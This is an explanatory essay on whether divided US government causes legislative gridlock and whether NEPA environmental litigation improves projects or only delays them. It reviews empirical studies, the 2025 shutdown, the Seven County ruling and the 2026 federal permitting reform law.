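They began with more than 2,000 failed bills from 1947 to 1992 that Congressional Quarterly, a publication that covers Congress, discussed in its yearly almanac. They kept a bill if a committee had held hearings on it, or if it had died without hearings because of a real disagreement over policy. They judged that 638 of these bills would have been important if passed. The president took a position on 519 of them, supporting 302 and opposing 217.

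For bills that presidents supported, party control made no significant difference to the number that failed. For bills that presidents opposed, an average of 3.4 failed per Congress under unified government and 13.3 under divided government. After adjusting for the state of the budget, the timing of the president's term and the activist mood of 1961–76, Edwards and colleagues estimated that divided government led to 6.7 extra failures per Congress. They also estimated that for every important law counted by Mayhew, 1.7 important bills failed under unified government and 2.5 under divided government.

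Presidents blocked the important bills they opposed at about the same rate under divided government (94%) as under unified government (92%). But they had many more important bills to oppose under divided government, because the other party decided which bills to take up.

This makes the 6.7 extra failures hard to interpret. Edwards and colleagues compare them with the roughly 12 important laws that an average Congress passed, and call them equivalent to a 56% increase in what unified government would have produced. But the comparison depends on which party would have controlled the unified government. Nearly all the divided Congresses in their data had a Republican president and a Democratic majority in at least one chamber. If Republicans had controlled Congress too, most of the bills those presidents opposed would never have had a hearing, so they would not have become law or counted as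 failures. Under a Democratic president, many of them might have passed.

Some of the bills may also have been attempts to provoke a blame-game veto, as with family leave under George H. W. Bush.

In their data, 250 of the 519 failed bills passed neither chamber, 90 passed only the House, 83 passed only the Senate, and 96 passed both but then failed in negotiations between the chambers or after a veto. If the Senate's filibuster had been the main obstacle in those years, far more bills should have passed only the House.

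### What to divide by

Sarah Binder measures the legislative agenda using unsigned New York Times editorials rather than bills. She lists every issue on which the newspaper calls for or discusses legislation, and counts an issue as salient if it appears in at least four editorials during a Congress. Her gridlock score is the share of salient issues that Congress and the president have not acted on by the end of that Congress.

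By this measure, the most productive Congress since the Second World War passed Johnson's Great Society programmes under unified government. The least productive were the divided Congresses of 1999–2000 and 2011–12, which each left almost three quarters of the salient issues unresolved. The unified Congress of 2009–10, which passed Barack Obama's health-care law, scored nearly 30 points better than its successor but still left immigration, gun control and global warming unresolved.

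The Congress of 2001–02 left only 34% of salient issues unresolved, although government was divided for most of that time. Eight of its 35 issues arose directly from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it acted on all eight. In veto-player terms, the attacks had made the status quo unacceptable to every player.

Binder concludes that unified control makes legislating easier, while polarised parties and disagreements between the House and the Senate make it harder. By her measure, gridlock has also risen over the decades, and party control alone cannot explain the rise.

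Dividing the number of laws passed by a different denominator can reverse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unified Congress passes 12 major laws and a divided one passes 10.

| | Unified | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Major laws passed | 12 | 10 |
| Pressing issues, according to newspapers | 30 | 20 |
| Laws as a share of pressing issues | 40% | 50% |
| Major bills that committees take up | 24 | 40 |
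| Laws as a share of major bills | 50% | 25% |

The same laws give different results depending on how the researcher compares the two Congresses. The unified Congress passed slightly more important laws than the divided one. It passed fewer per pressing issue, because the divided Congress happened to sit in a quieter period. It passed twice as many per bill considered, because the opposition majority in the divided Congress took up many bills that the president was bound to veto.

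Binder's agenda avoids the last of these problems better than Edwards and colleagues' list does, since she found no significant relationship between party control and the number of issues on her agenda. But a newspaper with different politics would have demanded action on different issues. Issues that Congress leaves unresolved also tend to come back. The 1990 Clean Air Act, for example, passed after a 13-year impasse, most of it under divided government. Mayhew's method counts this as one success, while a method that scores each Congress separately can count several failures before the success.

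Binder also defines success generously. She counted the 2012 renewal of the federal highway programme as action, although Congress renewed it for two years instead of the usual six because the parties could not agree on how to pay for it. She also counted the 2011 deal on the debt limit, which left much of the promised saving to a special committee that later failed to agree on any. She therefore thinks her gridlock score of 71% for 2011–12 is probably too low.

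### Landmark laws and ordinary ones

The effect of divided government may depend on how important a law is. In *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94*, Howell, Adler, Cameron and colleagues (2000) sorted all 17,663 public laws of the period into four levels of significance. They found that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws, the top level, by about 30%, had no real effect on important laws that fell short of landmark status, and increased the number of trivial ones.

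They argue that Mayhew missed the effect because he combined sets of laws that followed different patterns over time. Their 30% figure holds when they judge laws by what people thought of them at the time. Judgments made at the time and in hindsight each have a drawback. Journalists may exaggerate a law's importance because the fight over it was dramatic, while a specialist writing 20 years later may pick out a law because it turned out to matter, whatever its sponsors intended.

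A 30% fall from Mayhew's average for unified government would be about four laws per Congress, which is within the margin of error of his data. For *Divided Government and Significant Legislation* (2017), Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer compiled a list of significant acts from 1789 to 2010. Unified control was associated with about one more significant act per Congress in the nineteenth century and about four more in the twentieth, the same as a 30% fall from Mayhew's average.

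They also agree with Mayhew on his larger point. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns?* (2019), Benjamin Schneer said that the identity of the president seems to explain more of the variation in lawmaking than party control does. Nixon, for example, was far more successful with a Democratic Congress in 1969 than McKinley was with a Republican one in 1897. By their count, Congress was most productive from about 1927 to 1966 and has become less productive since, under both unified and divided government.

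Comparisons over such a long period are rough. Early Congresses had no formal budget process and passed many separate acts that a modern Congress would combine into one. Schneer also conceded that the choice of which laws count as significant is in some sense arbitrary, and that his team's list does not always match Mayhew's even for the same years.

### Is unified government ever really unified?

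Baumgartner, Brouard and colleagues (2012), in *Divided Government, Legislative Productivity, and Policy Change in the US and France*, suspected that studies had been separating unified from divided government at the wrong point. To account for the filibuster, they called government *strongly unified* only if the president's party held the House and enough Senate seats to end debate on its own. This was true for only six years between 1946 and 2006: 1963 to 1966 and the first two years of Carter's presidency. Government was *weakly unified* if the party held the House but had only an ordinary Senate majority, *weakly divided* if the opposition held one chamber, and *strongly divided* if it held both.

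They measured a law's importance by how much space Congressional Quarterly's almanac gave it. The yearly averages for 1948 to 2006 were:

| Type of government | All laws | Key laws |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly unified | 244 | 17.0 |
| Weakly unified | 210 | 10.6 |
| Weakly divided | 276 | 5.9 |
| Strongly divided | 173 | 12.0 |

Strongly unified government passed 42% more key laws than strongly divided government. (The paper's text gives the difference as about 60%, which does not match its own averages.) But the number of key laws did not fall steadily as government became more divided. Presidents whose party held both chambers by ordinary majorities saw no more key laws passed than presidents who faced opponents in both. The fewest key laws passed when different parties controlled the House and the Senate, which fits Binder's view that disagreement between the chambers matters in itself.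 Those years also had the most laws overall, so a count of all laws would have suggested the opposite.

The figure for strongly unified government depends on six years, four of which span the end of John F. Kennedy's presidency and the start of Lyndon Johnson's. Those four years had a booming economy, a civil rights movement and a landslide election, any of which could have produced both the large majorities and the laws.

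In France, government can be divided in two ways. The president and prime minister may come from rival camps (*cohabitation*), and the two chambers of parliament may have opposing majorities. Baumgartner and colleagues found no clear pattern in the total number of laws, but after adjusting for elections and session length, they found fewer key laws when both forms of division were present. The two coincided only from 1997 to 2002, when a left-wing government faced a right-wing president and Senate, so the result may reflect that particular government more than division itself. That government also introduced the 35-hour working week and civil unions, which are widely seen in France as important.

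Another weakness of their French list is that it partly measures how controversial a law was. An ordinary law could qualify if politicians referred it to the constitutional court before it took effect, and opposition parties do that to laws they dislike.

### Late budgets

American state budgets are a much cleaner test of the effects of divided government than counts of landmark laws. A state needs exactly one budget for each budget period, and state law sets the due date, while nobody can say how many landmark laws a country should pass in a year. However, budgets measure delay rather than laws that never pass.

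*Late budgets*, a study of state budgets from 1988 to 2007, found that 23% were not in place by the start of the financial year, mainly because of divided government and changes in the economy. It explains the delays as a *war of attrition*, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give in first. When revenue suddenly rises or falls, last year's budget no longer fits, so there is more to fight over.

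States with divided governments may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more evenly split voters, which could make budgets harder to agree on regardless of who holds office. In *Is Divided Government a Cause of Legislative Delay?*, Kirkland and Phillips (2018) dealt with this by comparing states that narrowly ended up with a divided government and states that narrowly avoided one. Each state holds separate elections for governor and two legislative chambers, so they used simulations to find the smallest vote swing that would have changed whether the government was divided. If a swing of half a percentage point would have been enough, the kind of government the state got was largely a matter of luck.

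They found that divided government causes delay. About 19% of the budgets they studied, from 1968 to 2010, were late, though the rate varied widely. New York and Wisconsin were often late whoever was in charge. The effect also depended on what happened when the deadline passed. In states where a late budget shuts down the government, Patricia Kirkland told the Niskanen Center, divided governments were no more likely to be late than unified ones. She suspects that politicians there expect voters to punish them. Where the old spending continues for a while, a late budget does politicians little harm.

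This fits the tax example from the theory of veto players, in which a worse fallback made players more willing to compromise. It also suggests that making disagreement more painful for veto holders could reduce gridlock without removing any vetoes. But they may hold out anyway, and the public would then bear much of the pain.

*Divided we reform?* found that American states were around 25% more likely to adopt a welfare reform under divided government between 1978 and 2010. It suggests that the governor and the two chambers compete for credit on a popular issue. The federal welfare reform of 1996 also passed under a Democratic president and a Republican Congress. Welfare may be unusual, since both parties wanted to be seen changing the system. The study also did not use close elections to rule out other differences between states. Still, it describes a situation that the simple veto model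 leaves out, in which both sides gain more from passing something than from blocking it.

### The shutdown of 2025

The federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, while Republicans held the presidency, the House and the Senate. The shutdown lasted 43 days, longer than any before it. The House had passed a temporary funding bill, but the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans had only 53 seats. Most Democrats refused to vote for it unless Congress extended health-insurance subsidies that were about to expire. The shutdown ended after eight members of the Democratic caucus voted with the Republicans. In return, they got little more on the subsidies than the promise of a later vote.

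By the usual definition, this was gridlock under unified government. By Baumgartner and colleagues' definition, the government was only weakly unified, and the shutdown looks much less surprising. The shutdown also shows the limits of penalizing missed deadlines, the remedy drawn from the state budgets. The penalty was severe, but each party expected voters to blame the other for it, so neither was in a hurry to settle. Republican senators could have weakened the filibuster by majority vote, as Donald Trump urged, but they chose to keep it.

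The same Congress sits until 3 January 2027, so its final record is not yet known. Its largest achievement so far is the tax and spending law of July 2025, which the Republicans passed through budget reconciliation with no Democratic votes. It has also passed laws with support from both parties, including one that regulates stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency) and one that makes websites remove intimate images published without consent. A count of laws gives each of these the same weight. Edwards and colleagues warned about this problem, noting that in 1981 Congress had bundled many important changes into single bills.

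Elections on 3 November 2026 will decide who controls the House and the Senate from January 2027. If the Democrats win either chamber, the Republicans will be unable to use reconciliation to pass anything the Democrats oppose. Unified control may matter more now than in most of the years Mayhew studied, because Congress did not use reconciliation until 1980 and the parties have since moved much further apart.

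### Are fewer laws a loss?

If divided government does prevent four landmark laws per Congress, those laws could have been mistakes of the kind Hamilton hoped the veto would stop, or good laws wrongly rejected. Edwards and colleagues decline to say which, and none of the counts measures the laws' quality.

Mayhew argued that there is little evidence that laws are worse or less coherent under divided government, but he based this judgement on examples rather than a systematic comparison. Smith thought that divided control probably does affect the content of laws. He pointed out that between 1961 and 1988, presidents vetoed 22.9 bills per Congress under divided government, compared with 13.7 under unified government. Under divided government, they also won far fewer of the votes on which they had taken a position. This is good evidence that unified government would have produced different laws,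 but it does not show which versions would have been better.

How long a law lasts is easier to observe than how good it is. Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether laws last longer when both parties vote for them, even though neither party would then seem to have a reason to repeal them when it regains power. The Clean Air Act of 1990, which a divided government passed with large majorities, is still the basis of American rules on air pollution. The tax reform of 1986 also had support from both parties, yet Congress raised the top income-tax rate in 1990 and again in 1993. The health-care law of 2010 passed without any Republican votes, but it survived Republicans' attempt to repeal it in 2017, when they controlled the whole government.

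A law may last because people are satisfied with it or because nobody can assemble the votes to change it. Vetoes protect bad laws as well as good ones, so a study of durability would have to separate these two cases. One sign would be whether a law's original opponents still try to repeal it once they have the power.

### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. Divided governments could keep passing important laws, as Mayhew claims, even if they pass 30% fewer landmark laws and more of their bills fail. It remains unclear how many important laws are lost, how many are only delayed, and whether the country is worse off as a result.

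Federal data will not answer these questions soon, because a Congress lasts two years and there have been only 40 since 1947. The parties, the Senate's rules and the size of bills have also changed in that time. The 50 states offer many more cases. *A Regression Discontinuity Design for Studying Divided Government* (Kirkland and Phillips, 2021) explains how to apply the close-election method to divided government more generally.

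Researchers still need a list of issues that does not depend on who wins. Before each state election, they could ask specialists and politicians from both parties which problems the next legislature should deal with. They could then follow each problem for ten years and record when a law passed, how much it changed existing policy and whether it was still in force. Suppose states that narrowly elected a divided government dealt with as many of the problems as states that narrowly elected a unified one, but took longer. The harm from divided government would then be delay. If they dealt with fewer, or only through half-measures, critics of divided government would have a much stronger case. To find out whether the laws that failed to pass were good ones, researchers would also have to compare results such as school performance or hospital costs between states that passed them and states that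 did not.

The method is limited to places where the parties are almost evenly matched. Each side there has good reason to think it will win the next election, so waiting is more attractive than it would be for a party with no prospect of full control. Estimates from close elections may therefore overstate how much divided government delays lawmaking elsewhere.

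## Does environmental litigation improve projects or only delay them?

Fukuyama's complaint about vetocracy covers lawsuits as well as votes in Congress. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, is at the centre of the dispute over such lawsuits. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they build, fund or approve, but it does not stop them from approving a project once they have properly studied its harms.

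NEPA also applies to private projects that need a federal permit, such as a pipeline across federal land. The amount of study depends on the expected harm. According to Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, about 95% of reviews are *categorical exclusions*, brief certifications that an action belongs to a type with no significant effects. If the effects are unclear, the agency writes a short *environmental assessment*. If a project will significantly affect the environment, the agency writes a full *environmental impact statement*, which compares the project with its alternatives. Fewer than 1% of reviews are full statements.

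Congress never discussed whether courts should review these studies. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that judges should check closely whether agencies had followed the law's procedures, but leave the final decision to the agency. Environmental groups had brought the case, *Calvert Cliffs*, against the Atomic Energy Commission. By March 1973, project opponents had filed 363 NEPA lawsuits.

### How a lawsuit over a study holds up a project

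Until December 2026, a dispute over a large project usually went through these steps:

1. The agency publishes a draft impact statement, takes comments from the public, and publishes a final version that responds to them.
2. It approves the project in a *record of decision*.
3. An opponent sues in a federal district court, arguing that the study left something out. The deadline was usually six years.
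4. The opponent may ask for a *preliminary injunction*, which stops work until the court has ruled.
5. If the judge finds the study inadequate, she can *vacate* the approval, meaning cancel it, or leave it in force while the agency corrects the study. Hite (2025), in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, describes cancellation as the ordinary remedy and injunctions as less common.
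6. The agency repeats the faulty part of the study and decides again. It can approve the same project, and opponents can then sue over the new study.

The opponent therefore cannot forbid the project, but delay alone can kill it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wind farm costs $500 million to build and will be worth $560 million to its developer, for a profit of $60 million. Each year of delay adds $20 million in construction costs and $10 million for staff, interest and land options. A one-year delay halves the profit, and a two-year delay removes it. If a lawsuit will stop work for three years, the developer would lose $30 million by waiting and then building, so it does better to give up now, even if its lawyers are certain they would win.

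By this calculation, a developer facing a one-year delay would pay up to $30 million to avoid it, however weak the opponent's case. Bennon and Wilson cite Boston's "Big Dig", a highway tunnel whose planners tried to avoid lawsuits by signing more than 1,500 agreements to reduce or offset its effects. These agreements accounted for half of the project's cost. Some of that money presumably made life better for people near the works, but groups with other aims could use the same threat of a lawsuit.

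A lawsuit can also delay a project without an injunction. A bank may not want to lend $500 million for a wind farm while a judge might still cancel its permit.

### Cape Wind

In 2001 a developer proposed a large wind farm in Nantucket Sound, off Massachusetts. Its opponents included wealthy owners of seaside homes, among them the energy billionaire Bill Koch, who openly described delay as part of his strategy. The federal government approved the project in 2010, and the developer won most of the lawsuits that followed. But at the end of 2014 the developer missed a deadline to secure financing, and the two utilities that had agreed to buy most of the power cancelled their contracts. The developer gave up the project in 2017.

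In 2016, after the developer had lost its contracts, a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have obtained better surveys of the seabed before approving the project. It ordered a new study but left the developer's lease in place. So at least one objection had merit, and it concerned information the developer would have needed before putting up turbines, but the ruling came too late to improve the project.

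Besides facing lawsuits, the project took nine years to win federal approval, and its electricity would have been expensive. A cheaper project might have survived the same delay.

### How often do opponents sue?

Bennon and Wilson followed 355 large transport and energy projects for which agencies completed environmental impact statements between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28% of them in court before construction, and 89% of those cases included a NEPA claim, so about a quarter of all the projects faced a NEPA claim. The litigation rate was nearly two thirds for solar farms, 50% for pipelines, 38% for wind farms and 31% for transmission lines.

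Other researchers describe NEPA lawsuits as rare. John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated that opponents challenge about one NEPA decision in 450. David Adelman and Robert Glicksman also call lawsuits rare, although they found that opponents challenge 20% of impact statements. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) puts the number of actions NEPA covers at over 100,000 a year and the number of federal court cases at 100 to 150.

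| Source | Share of what? | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | All federal actions under NEPA | 0.15% or less |
| Ruple and Race | All NEPA decisions | 0.22% |
| Adelman and Glicksman | Actions that need an impact statement | 20% |
| Bennon and Wilson | Large transport and energy projects with an impact statement | 28% |
| Bennon and Wilson | Solar farms among those projects | Nearly 66% |

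These figures hardly conflict. Agencies complete about 150 impact statements a year. If opponents sued over every one and over nothing else, the litigation rate across 100,000 actions would still be only 0.15%. A low overall rate is therefore almost useless for judging the risk to a large project.

The right denominator depends on the question. Someone asking whether lawsuits burden the government's routine work should count all its decisions, while a bank considering a pipeline loan should look at other pipelines. Bennon and Wilson's figure is more useful for the debate over infrastructure, but it covers only projects that reached a final impact statement, so it leaves out any that developers dropped earlier for fear of a lawsuit. Their solar figure also does not represent all solar projects, because many solar farms are on private land and need no federal impact statement.

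A project that attracts a lawsuit may still go ahead. In Bennon and Wilson's data, energy sectors with a lot of private finance had more lawsuits and more cancellations than transport, but also shorter reviews and a higher rate of completion. Private developers cancel projects for many reasons, such as a fall in the price of power, so the cancellations don't measure how many projects lawsuits stopped.

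Agencies have also found ways to avoid writing impact statements. They completed 1,776 in 1976, 577 in 1984, and between 120 and 167 a year from 2010 to 2018, partly because they pursued fewer projects with large effects. But they also used exclusions more often and designed projects to stay below the threshold for a full statement. Some decisions therefore moved to a process that involves less study, much as blocked bills can reappear as presidential memoranda.

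### What the results in court can show

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours easier permitting, examined 387 NEPA appeals from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, and the appeals court ruled an average of 4.2 years after the environmental review ended. Most of these objections appear to have caused years of delay and achieved nothing.

The cases that reach an appeals court are those both sides have fought longest. Adelman and Glicksman counted about 100 new cases a year in district courts and only about 25 appeals. About 35% of the district court cases settled. Bennon and Wilson cite a median of 534 days from start to finish for lawsuits against the Forest Service.

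The 4.2-year figure also measures how long the dispute lasted, and construction can continue during a dispute unless a judge stops it or a lender backs out. Federal agencies reported an average of 115 NEPA lawsuits and 32 injunctions a year between 2001 and 2013, which suggests that most lawsuits did not lead to an order to stop work. The Breakthrough Institute has since collected over 1,400 cases, which makes the averages more reliable, but the collection still leaves out projects that nobody challenged.

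Judges in NEPA cases decide whether the agency's study was adequate, so the agencies' 80% success rate does not show that 80% of the objections were to good projects. An agency can lose because it overlooked an alternative route, even if its own route was better, and a project that will destroy a wetland can survive a lawsuit because the study described the damage honestly. If agencies also settle the cases they expect to lose, the remaining cases will make objections look weaker than they were.

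The outcome of a lawsuit also depends on who is in office and who hears the case. Adelman and Glicksman found that plaintiffs were twice as likely to win in district court under George W. Bush as under Barack Obama. Bush's agencies may have written worse studies, but the party of the president who appointed the judge also made a difference. Under both presidents, plaintiffs were twice as likely to win in the Ninth Circuit, which covers much of the West.

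Adelman and Glicksman note that environmental groups win more often than other plaintiffs, and infer that these groups sue because they have a good case rather than to gain time. The higher win rate is some evidence that they do not sue over everything they dislike. But a group that only wanted delay would also look for a strong claim, since a strong claim is more likely to persuade a judge to stop the project.

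### Does the threat of a lawsuit improve other studies?

Hamilton thought the president's veto would work silently, by discouraging bad bills. In 1972 a federal appeals court similarly justified reviewing agencies' decisions under NEPA by arguing that the prospect of review should improve them. If it does, most of the benefit comes from projects that nobody challenges in court.

There is decent evidence that the threat of a lawsuit makes agencies work harder. Bennon and Wilson cite research on the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and dredges harbours. Its staff put more than twice as much effort into studies of controversial projects as into other studies, and districts that had already faced NEPA lawsuits put in more effort than average. Agencies also hired more environmental scientists, and some preferred accommodating a well-informed critic to spending months on a detailed reply.

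Ruple and Race found that agencies with longer reviews tended to face fewer lawsuits, and warned that faster reviews might bring more of them. They may be right, but agencies do very different work. The Forest Service, for example, sells timber, which attracts lawsuits for reasons that have little to do with how long its reviews take.

It is much less clear that the extra effort goes where it is needed. Courts usually defer to an agency on subjects it has studied, but are stricter about those it has left out. Opponents therefore look for a missing alternative or effect, and the agency protects itself by including everything, a practice known as *litigation-proofing*. Most of the impact statements that state highway departments drafted in the summer of 1971 had fewer than 15 pages. Federal guidance has recommended a limit of 150 pages since 1978, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. Between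 2013 and 2018, the average statement had 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices.

In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson cite, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental harm when deciding whether a project needed a full impact statement. A harmful project with no organised opponents might therefore get less study than a harmless one whose opponents are likely to sue.

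Some lawsuits clearly change a project. Kagan studied the Century Freeway in Los Angeles, which a court stopped in 1972 after the state had cleared a third of the route. In a 1979 settlement, the state agreed to build housing expected to cost $300 million, when the road's original budget was $500 million. The freeway opened in 1993 and cost about $2.2 billion. The housing benefited the people who moved into it. But according to Kagan, hardly anyone, even along the route, opposed building the freeway, and the public waited 21 years for it after the court's order.

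Bennon and Wilson think it is reasonable to believe that NEPA has helped the environment, because an agency that has to study a harm will sometimes avoid it. They do not think anyone can prove this from national trends, because Congress passed major laws on air, water and endangered species within a few years of NEPA, and nobody can observe the United States without NEPA. They make the same argument about the costs, which include projects that no one proposed because a lawsuit seemed likely.

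### The Supreme Court narrows the review

In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which concerned a planned railway of about 88 miles to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A federal board had approved the railway after an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court cancelled the approval, partly because the board had not sufficiently studied the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight participating justices voted to reverse the lower court.

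According to Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, the Court held that the board did not have to study drilling and refining. The Court also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on which effects to study and in how much detail. Agencies now have less reason to litigation-proof their reviews, because they are less likely to lose in court for leaving out a remote effect.

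The Court added that a faulty study does not necessarily justify cancelling an approval, unless there is reason to believe the agency might have rejected the project after a fuller study. An agency that badly wants a project may approve it whatever the study finds, and this test would then protect it from the consequences of a poor study. The test would be a sensible way to separate important objections from trivial ones only if agencies were neutral. The Institute for Progress's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* notes that the Court's remark is not binding and does not cover preliminary injunctions, which can stop a project for years before a court rules on the study.

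In *The Price of Speed*, Xuereb (2026) describes the ruling as part of a wider retreat from NEPA in 2025 that also involved the Trump administration and lawmakers from both parties. She accepts that the retreat grew partly out of good-faith calls to build housing and public transport faster.

### The permitting law of 2026

Congress then changed what a NEPA lawsuit can achieve by passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November 2026, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December. Donald Trump signed it on 3 December, as CBS News reported in *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

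Republicans could not have overcome a filibuster of the bill to speed up energy and infrastructure projects alone. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects*, 15 senators who caucus with the Democrats and 46 House Democrats supported it. Most Democrats voted against it, and some argued that the party should wait until January, when it will control both chambers. Clean energy and fossil fuel trade groups backed the bill, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it.

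Beveridge & Diamond's *BAAJA Delivers Long-Awaited Federal Permit Reform* (2026), a law firm's guide to the act as Congress passed it, sets out the new rules for lawsuits. The main changes for NEPA claims are:

| | Before | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Usually six years | Usually 150 days |
| First court | District court | Usually the appeals court for the area where the project is |
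| Who can sue | Anyone the decision harms, over an issue that anyone raised in comments | Someone who faces direct harm and, if the agency took comments, raised the issue in a detailed one |
| If the study is inadequate | The court can cancel the approval | The agency generally has up to 180 days to correct the study, and the approval stays in force |
| Preliminary injunction | Possible for a likely NEPA violation | Requires a likely violation of some other law |

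The 150-day limit for filing suit may matter less than it seems. Bookbinder, a lawyer who opposed the bill, thinks it gives people who took part in the review more than enough time, and says plaintiffs already try to sue quickly. According to Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026), the main benefit is reassuring lenders, who could not be sure for six years that nobody would sue.

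The rule that approvals stay in force is a much bigger change. The developer of the wind farm in the earlier example could keep building during a NEPA lawsuit and while the agency corrected its study. If lenders trusted the new rule, an opponent could no longer stop the project just by prolonging the case for three years. Cox, Castle & Nicholson considers this more important than the limit on injunctions, since courts already rarely stopped projects on NEPA grounds alone.

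### The case against the new law

Bookbinder's main practical objection to the new rules for NEPA lawsuits is that an agency has little reason to write a good study if a court can't cancel its approval of the project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra work on a study costs $2 million and reduces the chance of losing in court from 40% to 10%. If a loss would cancel the approval and cost the project $60 million, the extra work saves an average of $18 million. If a loss would only require a $1 million correction, the extra work saves an average of $300,000. An agency that cared only about lawsuits would do the extra work under the old rules but not under the new ones.

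The same numbers show why agencies litigation-proof their studies. Under the old rule, an agency had reason to spend up to $18 million on pages that improved nothing, provided that they reduced its expected loss from a lawsuit by as much. The new law weakens that incentive, so studies will probably get shorter, but agencies may cut useful work along with the padding.

A correction can also come too late. A study is supposed to inform a decision before anyone acts on it. If a developer clears a forest while the agency corrects its study, even a good correction cannot save the trees.

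Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, warns that NEPA becomes almost impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies, especially against officials who act in bad faith. Sankar writes for Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation that brings NEPA cases. This warning seems to be the strongest part of the opponents' argument. A conscientious agency may study a project properly without any threat, but a court order that leaves the approval in place gives little protection against an agency that has already made up its mind.

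Bookbinder concedes that the change is smaller than it looks. Judges had already become reluctant to cancel approvals because they knew an agency would probably reach the same decision after a better study. If he is right, many successful NEPA lawsuits delayed projects without changing the outcome, as supporters of the act have been saying.

The law scholar Stephen Vladeck, a trustee of Earthjustice, accepts that reviews have often taken far too long. In *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, he argues that *Seven County* had already made NEPA less useful for blocking projects, and that NEPA still forces agencies to explain themselves and slows the worst decisions. He also objects that BAAJA, which would reduce project reviews, reached the Senate floor without a hearing or a committee report.

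The act also limits agencies' power to revoke approvals. Wind farm developers wanted this protection because the Trump administration had moved against such projects. The argument about credible promises supports this limit, since a company is more likely to build if a later government cannot take away its permit. But it can also protect a permit for a harmful mine or oil project.

Lawyers disagree about how strong this protection will be. Bookbinder, writing about the bill as introduced, considered this part its biggest problem and feared it would put projects almost beyond the reach of federal law. Cox, Castle & Nicholson note that the Senate's version exempts action under "any applicable law or regulation", which critics think could leave the protection with little practical effect. Beveridge & Diamond confirm that the final act also exempts such action, so courts will have to decide how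 much the exemption covers.

### Will opponents use other laws?

Beveridge & Diamond think opponents may sue under other statutes, and Cox, Castle & Nicholson expect them to. They name the Endangered Species Act and the Federal Land Policy and Management Act, which governs much federal land. The new limits on remedies for NEPA violations do not apply to claims under these laws, so a judge can still stop a project or cancel its approval.

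The prediction is plausible because opponents already sue under these laws. Bennon and Wilson cite a 2006 study in which seven in ten lawsuits against the Forest Service relied at least partly on NEPA, so the other three in ten relied entirely on other laws. The share of NEPA claims that could be brought under other laws instead is unknown. A project that threatens a rare tortoise may violate the Endangered Species Act, but one that brings noise and traffic to a neighbourhood probably does not.

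Such a shift could make objections more informative. The Endangered Species Act limits the harm an agency may do to a protected species, so a lawsuit under it has to concern that species or its habitat, whereas a NEPA plaintiff could win by showing that the environmental review was missing a chapter. But people who mainly dislike the view might also start searching for a rare plant to sue over, and the court would then not consider their real objection.

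The act may also prompt opponents to object earlier. They can generally sue only over issues they raised in detailed comments, so Cox, Castle & Nicholson expect them to submit more detailed comments earlier in the review. Early objections are easier to address, since an agency can move a planned road more readily before construction begins. But people without lawyers may not know in time what they need to write, and Bookbinder notes that they will no longer be able to rely on an issue that only someone else raised.

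### What would show whether decisions get better?

Researchers would need to follow projects rather than lawsuits. They could start with every large project that enters federal review, including those that developers later abandon, and record how each one changed between first proposal and final approval. Several years later, they could measure how each project had affected water, wildlife and people nearby, and how much the delay had cost. Ecologists and engineers who did not know which projects had faced lawsuits could judge whether the changes were improvements.

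Projects that attract lawsuits are probably already more harmful or controversial than others, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. Where courts assign judges at random, researchers could compare similar projects that went before stricter and more lenient judges. If the projects before strict judges did less damage, and that benefit outweighed the extra delay, that would be good evidence in favor of litigation. If those projects were only finished later, critics of NEPA would have a much stronger case.

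This method would not capture how the threat of a lawsuit affects projects that nobody challenges. The new law offers a partial test, because agencies no longer risk losing an approval over a poor NEPA study. Researchers could compare how accurately studies from before and after December 2026 predicted each project's effects. But the law also imposed deadlines and exempted some projects, and *Seven County* had changed the rules only 18 months earlier. Reviews under the Endangered Species Act would make a useful comparison, because judges can still cancel approvals based on them, though an imperfect one, because the new law changed those reviews too.

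An earlier sign will be how often agencies change a project after a court orders them to correct its environmental review. If they almost never do, the missing information may have been unimportant, or agencies with a secure approval may not look hard at what they find. To find out which, independent experts could redo a random sample of the corrections and see whether they would have recommended the same project.

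## How many vetoes are worth having?

The 2026 permitting law removes one way of stopping a project and leaves several others. How many challenges a project should have to survive depends partly on how different reviewers' mistakes combine. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked this out for some simple organisations in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. In a *hierarchy*, every reviewer must approve a proposal, so each has a veto, while in a *polyarchy* one approval is enough.

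### Two reviewers

Suppose each reviewer passes 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. In a hierarchy of two, a proposal passes only if both reviewers approve it, so 81% of the good proposals (0.9 × 0.9) and 9% of the bad ones (0.3 × 0.3) pass. In a polyarchy of two, a proposal fails only if both reviewers reject it. They both reject 1% of the good proposals and 49% of the bad ones, so 99% of the good ones and 51% of the bad ones pass.

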